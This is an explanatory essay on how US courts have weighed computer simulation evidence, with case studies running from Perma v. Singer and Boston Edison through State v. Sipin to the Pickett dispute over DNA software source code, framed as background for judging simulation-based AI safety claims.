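# How courts have weighed simulation evidence and what that implies for AI safety claims

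## What simulation evidence is and how law tests it

Simulation evidence is the output of a computer calculation offered to a court or regulator as proof of what happened, what would have happened under other conditions, or what will happen. American courts have been ruling on it for about fifty years, in disputes over steam bills, car crashes, DNA and mergers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more important, because developers now test robots, self-driving cars and software agents (AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal) in simulation, and may cite the results as evidence that a product is safe. Courts would judge those results by legal tests developed in the older disputes.

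### One crash, shown two ways

Suppose a sedan brakes hard on a road with a 45 mph limit, hits a cyclist 110 feet into the skid, and stops after 130 feet. The cyclist's lawyer wants the jury to watch the crash on a screen.

An engineer hired for a car crash case might measure the skid marks, calculate the car's speed on paper and conclude that the driver was speeding. A graphic artist then draws that opinion frame by frame. The result is an animation, a computer-made picture of a witness's testimony. Butera (1998), in *Seeing Is Believing*, a guide for trial lawyers, pointed out that no physical law limits the artist, who can make the drawn car go at any speed.

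Alternatively, the engineer enters the positions of the objects, the length of the skid and the grip of the road into a program, which calculates how each object moved and how fast the car was going. The engineer forms an opinion about the speed only after seeing the program's result. This is a simulation, although the two videos might look identical.

In its simplest form the calculation takes one line. Ignoring the little speed lost in hitting the bicycle, a car that skids to a stop began the skid at speed

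v = √(2μgd)

where μ is the friction between tire and road, g is the acceleration of gravity (32.2 feet per second squared) and d is the length of the skid. With μ at 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, the sedan was doing about 52 mph. With μ at 0.4, which might suit a wet road, it was doing about 39. So a single input, invisible in the video, settles whether the driver broke the law.

FindLaw's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Michael Serge* gives the full opinion in a 2006 murder appeal that depended on this distinction. Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives, had shot his wife and said that she attacked him with a knife. Prosecutors showed the jury a fifteen-second animation of their own theory, in which he shot her as she knelt and a knife appeared beside her only afterwards. The animator had revised the drawings until they matched opinions that a pathologist and a state trooper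 had already formed. The film had no sound, blood or facial expressions. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld its use, holding that prosecutors had to show only that the animation fairly and accurately depicted the experts' evidence, that it was relevant, and that the danger of unfair prejudice did not outweigh its value. The court declined to decide what standard a simulation would have to meet, but it explained that simulations are a harder problem because they yield a result "that nobody can testify to with personal knowledge."

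Courts ask more of simulations mainly because a lawyer can cross-examine the engineer behind an animation about every step of the reasoning, whereas some of a simulation's steps are in the software, and questioning the engineer may not reach them. In his pretrial ruling in *Commonwealth v. Serge*, Judge Nealon wrote that a party offering a simulation must first prove the validity of the program's methods and science. He cited a three-part test that covers the computer, the inputs and equations, and the program's acceptance among scientists. He also quoted a federal court's worry that jurors may think they are watching "a repeat of the actual event." There is less evidence for this worry than for the concern about cross-examination. The Pennsylvania majority cited one controlled study, from 1999, in which computer displays had a negligible effect on jurors when the displays added no new information.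 Simulations do add new information, so the study provides little reassurance about them.

Lawyers use the two words loosely, and an exhibit's purpose, not its label, determines whether it is evidence. Federal Rule 107, in force since December 2024 (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025, *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*), covers "illustrative aids," which help a jury follow testimony and do not count as evidence. The drafters' note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* lists computer simulations among the examples. But if a party wants the jury to believe a disputed fact because a program calculated it, the simulation is evidence.

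### Reconstructing, comparing, predicting

The skid calculation reconstructs an event from the traces it left. The same program can also estimate where the sedan would have stopped at a different speed. At 45 mph on the dry road, it would have stopped after about 97 feet, 13 feet short of the cyclist. This counterfactual simulation changes only the speed and holds the rest fixed. Lawyers need a counterfactual simulation whenever the issue is whether somebody's fault made a difference. The program can also predict how many drivers would stop in time if the city set a 35 mph limit.

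Reconstructions, counterfactuals and predictions differ in what they can be checked against. A reconstruction of a crash has to fit the skid marks, the dents and the eyewitness accounts. Nobody can measure a crash that did not happen, so a counterfactual's credibility depends on the program's record on crashes that did. A prediction can eventually be checked against what happens, but often only after the decision that relied on it. A program's success at one of these tasks is therefore only partial evidence that it is fit for another, and Borelli observed in *The Computer as Advocate* (1996) that a technique may be generally accepted for one purpose and novel for another.

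### Verification and validation

Engineers check a simulation in two ways before they trust it. Verification checks that the software computes its equations correctly. For the skid program, someone enters 130 feet and 0.7 and sees whether the answer matches a pocket calculator's. Validation checks the results against real observations. Test drivers lock the brakes at known speeds, and someone measures the marks and compares the program's estimates with the true speeds. A program can pass verification and fail validation. If tires lose grip as they heat up but the formula assumes constant grip, the program will give the wrong speeds even though it computes the formula correctly.

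Suppose the test drivers used passenger cars on dry asphalt at 30 to 60 mph. The program's validated range would then include the sedan, if the road was dry, but not a loaded truck on gravel. The range is also limited to the kinds of results tested, so tests that confirmed the program's speeds would not confirm its calculations about the cyclist's injuries. The Expert Institute's *Computer Simulations in the Courtroom* likewise defines validation by tying a model's accuracy to its "intended uses."

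Validation leaves gaps even inside the range. O'Reilly's *Validation of Simulations*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, explains that engineers use simulation because experiments on large systems cost too much, so they validate only at selected points. They must then estimate how good the predictions are between and beyond those points, where they have no experimental results.

Courts have often looked hardest at a simulation's inputs. In *Schaeffer v. General Motors* (1977), one of two early cases in which Borelli found that courts had excluded simulations, the Massachusetts court was concerned with whether the starting data and equations were accurate and complete, not with the computer's arithmetic. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Engineering* (2025), part of a manual for federal judges, reports that courts still generally admit mathematical models so long as the inputs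 reflect the actual facts. It cites a 2024 ruling against testimony whose inputs were speculative and did not match the defendants' operations. The guide also states that where many devices interact, no amount of modeling can predict how they will ultimately perform, and engineers have to monitor the real system in operation.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

A trial judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury (or the judge, where there is no jury) may consider a piece of evidence. Weight is how much admitted evidence counts. A successful objection to admissibility removes the simulation from the case, whereas a lawyer raises an objection to weight on cross-examination, and the jury may reject it.

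For much of the twentieth century, American judges relied on scientists to decide whether a scientific method was reliable. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Federal and state courts widely adopted this Frye test, and Pennsylvania still used it when its courts heard *Serge*. The judge identifies the relevant field and then asks whether its members accept the principle and the technique. This test is awkward to apply to simulations because a method that is routine to software engineers may be new to accident investigators, so the result depends on which field the judge chooses.

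In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court dropped Frye as the exclusive test in federal courts. Judges now have to examine the method itself, whereas under Frye they could "essentially count heads," as the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) puts it. The Court listed five factors, none of them decisive: whether anyone has tested or could test the method, whether it has gone through peer review and publication, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A good validation study of a simulation provides evidence on both testing and error rate, which makes it about the most useful evidence a party can offer.

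In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals, relying partly on a study in which infant mice had developed a different cancer. The Court upheld the experts' exclusion because of the "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion. An engineer who uses a program validated on cars to simulate a truck on gravel is open to the same objection. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to all experts, including engineers. The National Academies engineering chapter argues that the Daubert factors are often better suited to testing hypotheses than to analyzing designs. However, a claim about how often a machine fails looks much more like a hypothesis than a design analysis.

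Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now carries these decisions in its text. Under the version in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a qualified expert may testify if the party offering the testimony shows the judge that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury or judge understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
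3. the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion is one that those methods, reliably applied to the facts at hand, can support.

The side that offers a simulation must show that it is reliable. The opponent doesn't have to prove the program wrong but does have to object, because otherwise the judge need not rule on reliability. Before the 2023 amendment, many judges left doubts about an expert's data, or about how the expert applied a method, for the jury to weigh. The committee that drafts the rules called those rulings incorrect.

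The party must show that the method is reliable, not that the answer is correct, so two experts with conflicting simulations may both testify. The drafters noted in 2000 that rejecting expert testimony was the exception rather than the rule. The 2023 amendment also aims to keep experts from overstating their conclusions. If validation tests of the skid program showed errors of up to 5 mph, the engineer could tell the jury that the sedan was probably doing between 47 and 57 mph, but not that it was doing exactly 52. Judges may also ask whether the expert did the research independently of the lawsuit or in order to testify.

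Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI system's output, but it does not clearly cover output that a party offers without an expert. In May 2026, the federal committee was still studying a proposed Rule 707 for such output, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

### Regulators and arbitrariness review

The rules of evidence for trials generally do not bind regulators. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most US federal agencies, an agency that holds a formal hearing may receive any oral or documentary evidence, but is supposed to exclude irrelevant or repetitious material. Agencies usually write general rules without a trial-type hearing. An agency can therefore accept a manufacturer's simulation that no judge has screened, and its own staff decide whether the simulation is good enough.

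People harmed by the decision can usually challenge it in court, where judges ask whether it was "arbitrary" or "capricious." The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after the government withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. It loses if it ignored an important aspect of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence before it. Judges may not overturn a decision just because they would have chosen a different model. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided the same month, the Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A simulation could therefore help a product win approval and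 still face a full Rule 702 challenge years later, when an injured customer sues.

### World models

People wrote the skid program's rules for how a car moves. A world model instead learns from recordings to predict what an environment will do next in response to an agent's actions. The recordings might be robot video paired with motor commands, or logs of what a website displayed after each click. Given the present state and a proposed action, the model generates the next state; the agent reacts, and the cycle repeats until the agent has worked through a whole task without acting in the real world. A developer would use the results mainly for prediction and comparison, such as to support a claim that a robot's policy (the learned program that turns observations into actions) will fail in fewer than one attempt in a thousand, or that a new version is no more dangerous than the last, including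 in situations too hazardous to stage. Verification can establish less here, because nobody wrote equations of motion to check the software against. Confidence in the results depends almost entirely on validation, which tests how closely the agent's behavior inside the model matches its behavior outside.

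## Boston Edison and Sipin: the basic test for simulations at trial

In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of nearly $7 million against the Singer Company, the sewing machine maker, in a dispute over a car safety device. The evidence included a simulation that nobody had validated, run on a program that Singer's lawyers never saw. Over the next thirty years, state courts developed conditions for simulation evidence that this one would probably not have met.

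### Perma Research and the undisclosed program

*Perma Research & Development Co. v. Singer Co.* (1975) concerned a device meant to prevent skids by pumping a car's brakes automatically. Judge Duffy, who tried the case without a jury in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, explained how it worked. The speedometer cable spun a set of weights, which shifted and tripped a switch when the spinning suddenly slowed. A vacuum then drew fluid out of the brake system, easing the brakes, until a pressure switch cut off the vacuum and the brakes came back on. The inventor's company, Perma, assigned its patents to Singer in December 1964, and Singer abandoned the project thirteen months later. Perma sued, arguing that Singer had taken on a duty to use its best efforts to perfect and sell the device, and Singer replied that nobody could have perfected it.

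Perma therefore had to show how an improved device would have performed, although no improved device existed. Two experts testified that engineers could have made the device work. One relied on data from the other, whose data came from a computer program. According to the dissent in the Second Circuit's *Perma Research & Development v. the Singer Company* (1976), the program calculated a series of stops by a 1968 Thunderbird fitted with a hypothetical anti-skid unit. Neither expert had tested Perma's device or seen it operate.

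The majority dealt with the simulation in one paragraph. Justice Clark, a retired member of the US Supreme Court sitting with the appeals court, wrote that it might have been better practice for the lawyers to arrange delivery of the underlying data and theorems before trial. But he found that the trial judge had not abused his discretion by letting the experts rely on the simulation, and that Singer had not shown that it lacked an adequate basis for cross-examining them. The majority also had evidence that did not depend on the simulation. In 1965 Singer's research laboratory had examined the device and estimated that a $30,000 redesign could overcome its main safety problem. That is better evidence than the simulation because the laboratory's engineers examined the real device.

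Judge Van Graafeiland dissented, writing that he was not prepared to accept "the product of a computer as the equivalent of Holy ..." He thought the simulation proved far too little because Perma's experts had calculated only stopping distances. The device also had to be fail-safe, leaving the driver with ordinary brakes if it broke. The experts had left out engine stalls and loss of vacuum, although Singer's laboratory had blamed the safety problem on the device's dependence on vacuum. Experts on both sides agreed that the accepted procedure was to validate a simulation against a prototype, and one of Perma's own said that the only way to determine the device's behavior was "to go out and test it."

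Van Graafeiland objected at least as strongly to the secrecy. Perma's computer expert had refused to reveal how he had programmed the computer, saying the program was proprietary, and the trial judge backed him even though Singer's lawyers promised to keep it confidential. Van Graafeiland wanted the opponent to get the program early enough to examine and test the inputs, the program and the outputs before trial. He argued that a program written for a lawsuit lacks a safeguard that computerized business records have, because a company depends on those records every day and so has a reason to keep them accurate. A programming error can recur in run after run without being visible in the tidy output. He also found the majority's reasoning circular, since Singer could hardly show what its cross-examination had missed without seeing the program.

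The dissent's last point is hard to answer. The majority also gave later judges little guidance. *Computer Simulations*, a 1986 note in the Indiana Law Review, observed that the court never specifically discussed its process for admitting the evidence. The note also described *McDonnell Douglas v. United States* (1982), in which a company offered simulations to prove that it had turned a missile design into something that worked, as patent law required. The court found the simulations inadequate because later physical tests had revealed significant flaws in the design. It left open how it would have ruled without those tests.

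### The steam bill at One Beacon Street

A better-developed test came from a dispute over steam bills. The former owners of a Boston office building had bought steam from the Boston Edison Company, and their bills seemed too high no matter how much they conserved. The building manager eventually shut the steam off and found that the meter still registered a flow, at 18 percent. Someone had installed the metering system incorrectly during construction. Edison had charged $3,756,531 for the disputed period, 1974 to early 1979.

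Edison admitted that it had overcharged, so the dispute was over the amount. It calculated an error of 4 percent using a correction formula from the meter's manufacturer, averaged that with the owners' figure of 18 percent, and offered $93,765 based on the resulting 11 percent. The owners objected that this assumed the error had stayed constant for five years. Because the meter was useless, they needed another way to find out how much steam the building had actually used.

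They used TRACE, a program for designing heating and cooling systems. The engineers running it entered the building's materials, architectural details, location, equipment and operating patterns, and the weather. TRACE applied standard heat-transfer equations to calculate how much energy the building would have needed. The overcharge was the difference between what Edison had billed and what the building had needed. The jury awarded $650,000, about seven times Edison's offer, and interest at 12 percent raised the judgment to nearly $1.6 million.

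The owners' experts had also adjusted the program until its results closely matched the building's actual consumption in a year when the meter was working. The trial judge found that TRACE predicted buildings' energy use to within 10 percent, and the owners added 10 percent to its figure for steam. This protected Edison in case the figure was too low. If a building had used 100 units and the program estimated 90, the owners would concede 99. But a program adjusted to fit a particular year will naturally fit that year. A tougher check would have been to predict another year when the meter was working, without further adjustment. The published opinion mentions no such check.

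In *Commercial Union Ins. Co. v. Boston Edison Co.* (1992), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected every ground of Edison's appeal. Edison argued that the simulation's results were hearsay. The court answered that experts may rely on calculations done by hand, so they may rely on the same calculations done faster by a computer. Edison also argued that the wrong scientists had accepted TRACE, and that the acceptance that mattered was that of specialists in measuring fluid flow. But about 80 percent of the program's users were heating and cooling engineers, and the court saw no reason to have it judged by specialists who did not use it.

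The court rejected Edison's best argument, which was that engineers' acceptance of TRACE for predicting a building's future consumption or comparing designs did not prove it could reconstruct past consumption. Engineers had modeled more than 40,000 buildings with TRACE, California had approved it for the energy analysis that developers of multi-story buildings had to submit, and some users had already used it to reconstruct past consumption. The only difference in this case was that the inputs were historical facts instead of assumptions. The court's conclusion looks right, because knowing the actual weather and operating hours should, if anything, make the calculation easier to trust than a forecast.

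### Three requirements and what they exclude

The Massachusetts court said it would treat simulations like other scientific tests and admit one only on a sufficient showing that:

1. the computer is functioning properly;
2. the inputs and underlying equations are sufficiently complete and accurate, and the other side has received them so that it can challenge them;
3. the appropriate community of scientists generally accepts the program.

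The requirement that the computer work properly excludes results corrupted by faulty equipment. It rarely matters now because courts do not make a party prove that its computer works unless the opponent raises a doubt, as the Missouri Court of Appeals explained in *Bray v. Bi-State Development Corp.* (1997).

The requirement about inputs and equations excludes a simulation that is built on guesses, omits something important enough to change the answer, or has workings the opponent has had no chance to examine. Perma's simulation would have been open to challenge on each count. But the Massachusetts court did not go as far as Van Graafeiland, because it required disclosure of the equations but not of the program's code. Edison complained that neither it nor the judge had seen the thousands of pages of code. The court replied that judges need not check code themselves, since they can rely on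 general acceptance among scientists. The trial judge had found the code proprietary, and the court declined to decide whether that mattered to Edison's own need to see it, because Edison had asked too late, after one trial date had passed. Edison was still much better informed than Singer had been. It had every input and nine manuals setting out the equations, and one of its experts had written similar programs.

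The general acceptance test, which is the Frye test applied to software, excludes a program that experts in the field dispute or have never adopted. How much it excludes depends on how closely the judge examines whether the field accepts the program. In Boston Edison, the trial judge read affidavits from both sides and articles about TRACE, questioned the owners' main experts for three hours, and issued seven pages of findings on acceptance alone.

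Other courts adopted the test but often accepted less proof. The Missouri court noted that courts in Nebraska and Ohio had expressly used it. In the Nebraska case, *Kudlacek v. Fiat* (1994), the court found acceptance based on an accident expert's testimony that the world's largest failure-analysis firm regularly used the program and that experts in the field generally relied on it. In the Ohio case, *State v. Clark* (1995), the court found it enough that the software had featured in other cases and that another witness had testified at a trial after using it. With this kind of reasoning, one court after another can admit a program without anyone testing it.

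In *Bray*, a woman fell from a curb in a dim parking garage in St. Louis. The garage's engineer offered a computer-generated chart that put the light where she fell at three to six foot-candles, which he considered bright enough for a person to see a curb. He testified that engineers relied on the software and that his own light meter readings generally agreed with it. The Missouri Court of Appeals found this sufficient, though it remarked that the Massachusetts requirements alone did not precisely match what courts demanded in practice. The woman's engineer had also taken readings, and had found one foot-candle or nothing measurable. But he took them after his deposition and her lawyers did not disclose them in time, so the trial judge excluded them and the jury never heard about them. A simulation can therefore look well validated at trial because contrary measurements were excluded for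 procedural reasons.

### Who was driving the BMW?

In March 2000 a BMW convertible left a rural road in Washington State at high speed. It tore out a mailbox anchored in concrete, then hit a tree rear-first. Both men in the car, Michael Sipin and his friend David Taylor, were thrown out, and Taylor died. Neighbors had seen the car speed past but not who was driving. Prosecutors charged Sipin, the car's owner, with vehicular homicide. He said Taylor had been driving.

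To prove otherwise, the state called Ronald Heusser, an engineer who had simulated the crash with a commercial program, PC-Crash. The Washington Court of Appeals described his method in *State v. Sipin* (2005). He tried various speeds and turns until the simulated car followed the tire tracks police had recorded. Then he entered each man's weight and body type, and the program calculated how their bodies would have moved inside the car. He inferred from those movements who had been driving.

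Heusser cited two studies in support of the program. One, from 1996, compared simulations with staged collisions and found that the program predicted the cars' speeds well. The other, from 1999, introduced a very simple model of a human body for simulating pedestrians struck by the outside of a car. Heusser conceded that no study had validated the program for people hitting the inside of a car, but said the same principles governed both. Sipin's lawyers objected but didn't call their own expert. The trial judge admitted the testimony, and the jury convicted Sipin.

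After the verdict, Sipin's side found experts to challenge the simulation. Brian McHenry, who had helped create crash-simulation programs, declared that nobody had validated any computer model for predicting occupants' movements in detail. Boyd Allin, of the firm that distributed PC-Crash in North America, called Heusser's use "an overextension of the capabilities of the model." Allin added that the program could not calculate how much speed a car loses when it pulls a pole out of the ground, as this car had done with the mailbox. This gave reason to doubt even the car's simulated path, on which the rest of the simulation depended.

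The appeals judges then read the manuals and found a warning in the user manual that, at speeds above 25 mph, a simulated body could pass through the outline of the vehicle and rebound unrealistically. The manual had no guidance on modeling airbags or a removable hardtop that comes off in the crash, and the BMW had both. Heusser had not used an available add-on with a more detailed occupant model, which could handle only one person, 5 feet 9 inches tall and sitting normally when the impact began. The judges also searched the engineering literature for a study validating the program for this purpose and found none.

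The Court of Appeals of Washington reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial, with a new hearing on the software. Prosecutors had argued that no hearing was ever necessary because Heusser had merely applied the laws of physics with a computer instead of a slide rule. The Massachusetts court had used much the same comparison to reject Edison's hearsay objection. The Washington judges thought the comparison left open whether this program applied those laws well enough to locate two bodies in a tumbling car. They adopted the Massachusetts requirements but added a condition to general acceptance: scientists must accept the program as "valid for the purposes at issue in the case." They presented this as what other courts already held, although the Massachusetts wording contains no such limit.

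### Why validation for cars did not cover people

Another panel of the same court had approved PC-Crash a year earlier. In *State v. Phillips* (2004), a driver had crossed the center line, left the road and sheared a telephone pole in two, killing one passenger. He admitted driving but claimed that he had kept to the speed limit and swerved to avoid a deer. The state used PC-Crash to challenge his story. Accident investigators agreed that the program was reliable for the motion of a vehicle in a single impact, so the evidence was admissible. The judges in *Sipin* saw no conflict between that decision and their own.

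The two tasks use the same physics, but the program has to model different things for each. To trace a car's path, it has to represent one heavy object, the grip of its tires and the forces of a collision. To trace the people inside, it has to represent jointed bodies striking seats, a steering wheel, an inflating airbag and each other, and then do it again when the car hits something else. A small error in when a body meets the dashboard changes where it goes next. Investigators also have much less evidence for checking the simulated movement of the people, because tire tracks record the car's whole path but the scene shows only where the bodies came to rest.

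Heusser's adjustments could not fill this gap. He tried different speeds until the simulated car followed the tracks, which gave him a plausible path for the car but did not show whether the program would then throw the passenger left or right. His point about shared principles did not help much either. Newton's laws apply to occupants and pedestrians alike, but validation tests a particular program's simplifications, and nobody had tested the simplifications for the inside of a car.

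Edison had also argued that acceptance for one use did not extend to another, and it lost. The cases are consistent because of what each program was used to calculate. TRACE calculated a building's energy consumption whether the year was past or future, and the owners had compared its results with a year of good meter readings from the same building. PC-Crash had a track record of calculating vehicle speeds, but Heusser used it to calculate the movements of people. Validation for one use does not carry over to another when the new use requires a different kind of result or relies on parts of the program that the earlier tests did not cover.

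The Washington judges did not find that PC-Crash was wrong about Sipin. They said it was not their job to decide whether a method was correct, and that they might have misunderstood the manuals. Washington's appeal rules also helped Sipin. The trial judge had rejected his new evidence as too late, but the state's appeals courts decide general acceptance afresh and may look beyond the trial record. The conviction might well have stood under the deferential review that Singer received in 1976.

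### Should courts judge the program as a whole?

A federal judge took a more permissive view in litigation over the Yamaha Rhino, a small off-road vehicle that injured riders said was prone to roll over. Their expert, Ronald Carr, simulated several accidents with HVE-SIMON, a program built for crashes on ordinary roads. The program's maker supplies hundreds of vehicle models, each a set of specifications for a particular car. The maker had never simulated an off-road vehicle, but it agreed to help Carr create a model of the Rhino. Nobody ran the tire tests it recommended, and several other properties of the vehicle were estimates. The maker later expressed hesitation about the accuracy of the results.

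Judge Coffman of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky admitted the simulations anyway in *In Re Yamaha Motor Corp. Rhino ATV Products Liability Litigation* (2011). In her view, HVE-SIMON had to be reliable, not the Rhino model. She wrote that it would make little sense to require testing, peer review and general acceptance for each of the hundreds of models. Yamaha did not dispute the program's general validity. An outside review it sponsored had found serious shortcomings in the Rhino model, but she treated those as questions about the accuracy of the inputs, which Yamaha could raise on cross-examination. She followed a 2006 ruling, *Montgomery v. Mitsubishi*, that had let an expert use a Toyota's specifications to simulate a Mitsubishi.

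This approach has practical advantages. Few vehicles will ever have a peer-reviewed simulation, so a strict rule would bar reconstructions of the unusual ones. Repeating an accident at full scale is seldom an option either. COMSOL's *Using Simulation Software in the Courtroom* (2019), an article from a company that sells such software, describes a case in which a judge accepted a simulation partly because re-enacting the accident would have been impractical and unwise. Cross-examination also works reasonably well when the dispute is about a number that both sides can see. Yamaha knew which values Carr had estimated and could tell the jury, whereas Singer had not been able to make that kind of challenge.

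The reasoning is weaker when the flaw is in the program itself and better data would not have fixed it. Carr could have tested the tires and entered the results, but no data would have given Heusser a validated way to simulate two people inside a convertible with PC-Crash. Under the whole-program approach, the court would probably have admitted the evidence in Sipin's case, because accident investigators accepted PC-Crash in general and the occupant model came with it. The Rhino simulations had some of the same problem. Judge Coffman cited a published validation paper on HVE-SIMON but did not discuss whether a program validated for road vehicles could be trusted with an off-road one, and correct specifications alone would not settle that. With a world model, program and input would be even harder to separate, because nobody enters each vehicle's stiffness by hand, and a mistake about one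 vehicle may be a fault in the model itself.

She also reasoned that Yamaha had not claimed the software mishandled the values Carr gave it. That reasoning addresses verification, but Yamaha had also complained about validation.

Other judges have been stricter. Judge Coffman acknowledged that a federal court in Maine had struck a simulation in *Reali v. Mazda* (2000) because a critical input was unreliable. In *Bullock v. Freightliner*, a truck crash case in Colorado, the court refused to let a witness vouch for a simulation by testifying that the software was the worldwide standard. The court said the program's reputation would not help authenticate "the particular modeling analysis conducted in this case." Authentication is a separate requirement, under which a party must show that an exhibit is what the party says it is. Judge Coffman suspected that the Rhino model's flaws were an authentication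 problem, but she did not rule on that because Yamaha had not raised it.

Her decision is a trial court ruling that other courts need not follow, and it has become less persuasive since the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. A manufacturer in Yamaha's position today could argue that the judge, not the jury, must decide whether estimates like Carr's are a sufficient basis for an expert's conclusions.

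## Pickett and Gissantaner: access to the source code of DNA software

In the steam and crash cases, an opponent could compare a program's answer with something physical, such as a meter reading or a tire track. Programs that interpret mixed DNA samples report a ratio of two probabilities, which nobody can measure directly. Defense lawyers have therefore asked for the source code, the instructions that the programmers wrote, in addition to the inputs and equations that the Massachusetts test required. In early 2021, two American appeals courts ruled on this software a month apart. One ordered prosecutors to disclose a program's code, and the other reinstated DNA evidence that a trial judge had excluded.

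### How the software weighs a mixture

Forensic laboratories examine a standard set of places on the genome, called loci, where people tend to differ. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. Equipment plots each allele as a peak on a chart, and more DNA generally produces a taller peak. An analyst can read off the pair when the sample comes from one person, but the peaks overlap when it comes from three. An allele may fail to appear because there was too little DNA, a stray fragment may add a peak, and the process that copies the DNA leaves small false peaks beside the real ones.

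Probabilistic genotyping software searches for combinations of contributors that could have produced the chart. The program proposes a pair of alleles and a share of the DNA for each contributor, calculates the peaks that would result, and compares them with the real ones. Then it changes an allele or a share and compares again, usually keeping a change that improves the fit and sometimes keeping one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck on the first decent explanation. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. Over many thousands of steps, the program spends most of them on explanations that fit well. The fraction of steps in which a contributor has a given pair of alleles is the program's estimate of the probability that the contributor really has that pair.

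The program reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(peaks, if the suspect contributed) / P(peaks, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

This ratio is the probability the program gives the suspect's pair of alleles, divided by the share of the population that has that pair. Suppose the program spends 80 percent of its steps on the suspect's pair, and 4 percent of people have that pair. The ratio for this locus is 0.80/0.04, or 20. The program multiplies the ratios from different loci, so ten loci like this one would give 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

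The program uses random numbers to sample, so a second run on the same data takes a different path. If that run spent 79 percent of its steps on the suspect's pair, the ratio for that locus would be 19.75. If the ratio fell that much at all ten loci, the combined ratio would fall from 10.2 trillion to 9.0 trillion. That difference would hardly matter to a jury, but a large difference may mean that the program has not sampled enough or cannot resolve the mixture. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) explained in *People v Wakefield* that analysts check whether runs agree and can have the program take more steps.

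A likelihood ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA. If 1,000 people were equally likely to have left it, a ratio of 20 would raise the suspect's chance from 0.1 percent to only about 2 percent. A jury also can't determine from the ratio how the DNA got there.

### Pickett and the eight-year reading assignment

In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man a few blocks away and found two guns and a ski mask along the escape routes. Conventional DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask but could not interpret the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on a revolver.

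New Jersey's criminal courts still used the Frye test, so the court held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted TrueAllele. Mark Perlin, the Cybergenetics co-founder who designed the software, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code and for the records of its testing, bugs and changes. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the state's Appellate Division, describes the dispute that followed.

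Perlin objected that the code was a trade secret. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would find his code valuable. He also said the code was immaterial because the company had supplied more than thirty validation studies and publications and let outsiders test the program online. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, and he estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all.

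Cybergenetics offered to let a defense expert inspect the code on an isolated computer, under supervision and video recording, and take notes by hand. An expert who breached the terms would automatically owe $1,000,000. After negotiations, the company dropped some conditions, including a demand that the expert surrender the notes, but kept the handwriting rule and the automatic liability. The state also wanted the defense to carry $3,000,000 in insurance. Pickett's side accepted an isolated computer and agreed to exclude anyone with an interest in competing software, but its expert, Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the code, copy excerpts and consult other specialists. The trial judge refused the defense request, pointing out that the state's offer was still open.

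The appeals court reversed him. It held that defendants may examine the code and development records of novel DNA software, under a protective order, if they show a particularized need. A judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and any other factors unique to the case. Pickett had shown such a need, largely through Adams's detailed declaration.

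The judges' main reason was that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A technician can check a breathalyzer against a blood test, but no corresponding measurement exists for TrueAllele. They concluded that the closest substitute was examining whether the code did what the science required.

The New Jersey judges also gave little credit to the developer's own studies. Of thirty-six validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. In 2016, a White House advisory council had recommended that independent groups evaluate both whether such methods are valid and whether the software carries them out correctly. No independent group had done the second evaluation for TrueAllele. In engineering terms, the state had offered validation and the court also wanted verification. Eighteen courts had already refused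 to order independent review of the code. The judges called this body of authority a "house of cards," tracing much of it to a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that relied on two studies co-written by Perlin.

The court had the stronger argument on secrecy. Experts for opposing companies routinely examine source code in civil cases. The judges noted that the model protective order in the Northern District of California, which hears some of the country's most valuable patent disputes, has no automatic financial penalty. An order that gives rival technology companies enough protection should also be enough when a public defender's expert examines the code. Perlin himself estimated that a review would take eight and a half years, which showed that an expert limited to reading the code on a screen and taking handwritten notes could do little meaningful review.

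The court's examples of hidden errors vary in quality. The best is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's crime laboratory developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. Reviewers of its code found that it dropped some loci from the calculation without notifying the user, and they found no sign of this in the program's publications or validation materials. A federal judge later made the code public (Route Fifty, *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*, 2017).

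The example of STRmix, a competing program developed by government agencies in New Zealand and Australia, is much weaker. The court wrote that independent reviewers of the code uncovered false results in sixty cases. But a footnote quotes a news report that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same, and the court conceded elsewhere that testing had revealed the errors before anyone found them in the code. Less than two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a list of what it considered incorrect comments about its program.

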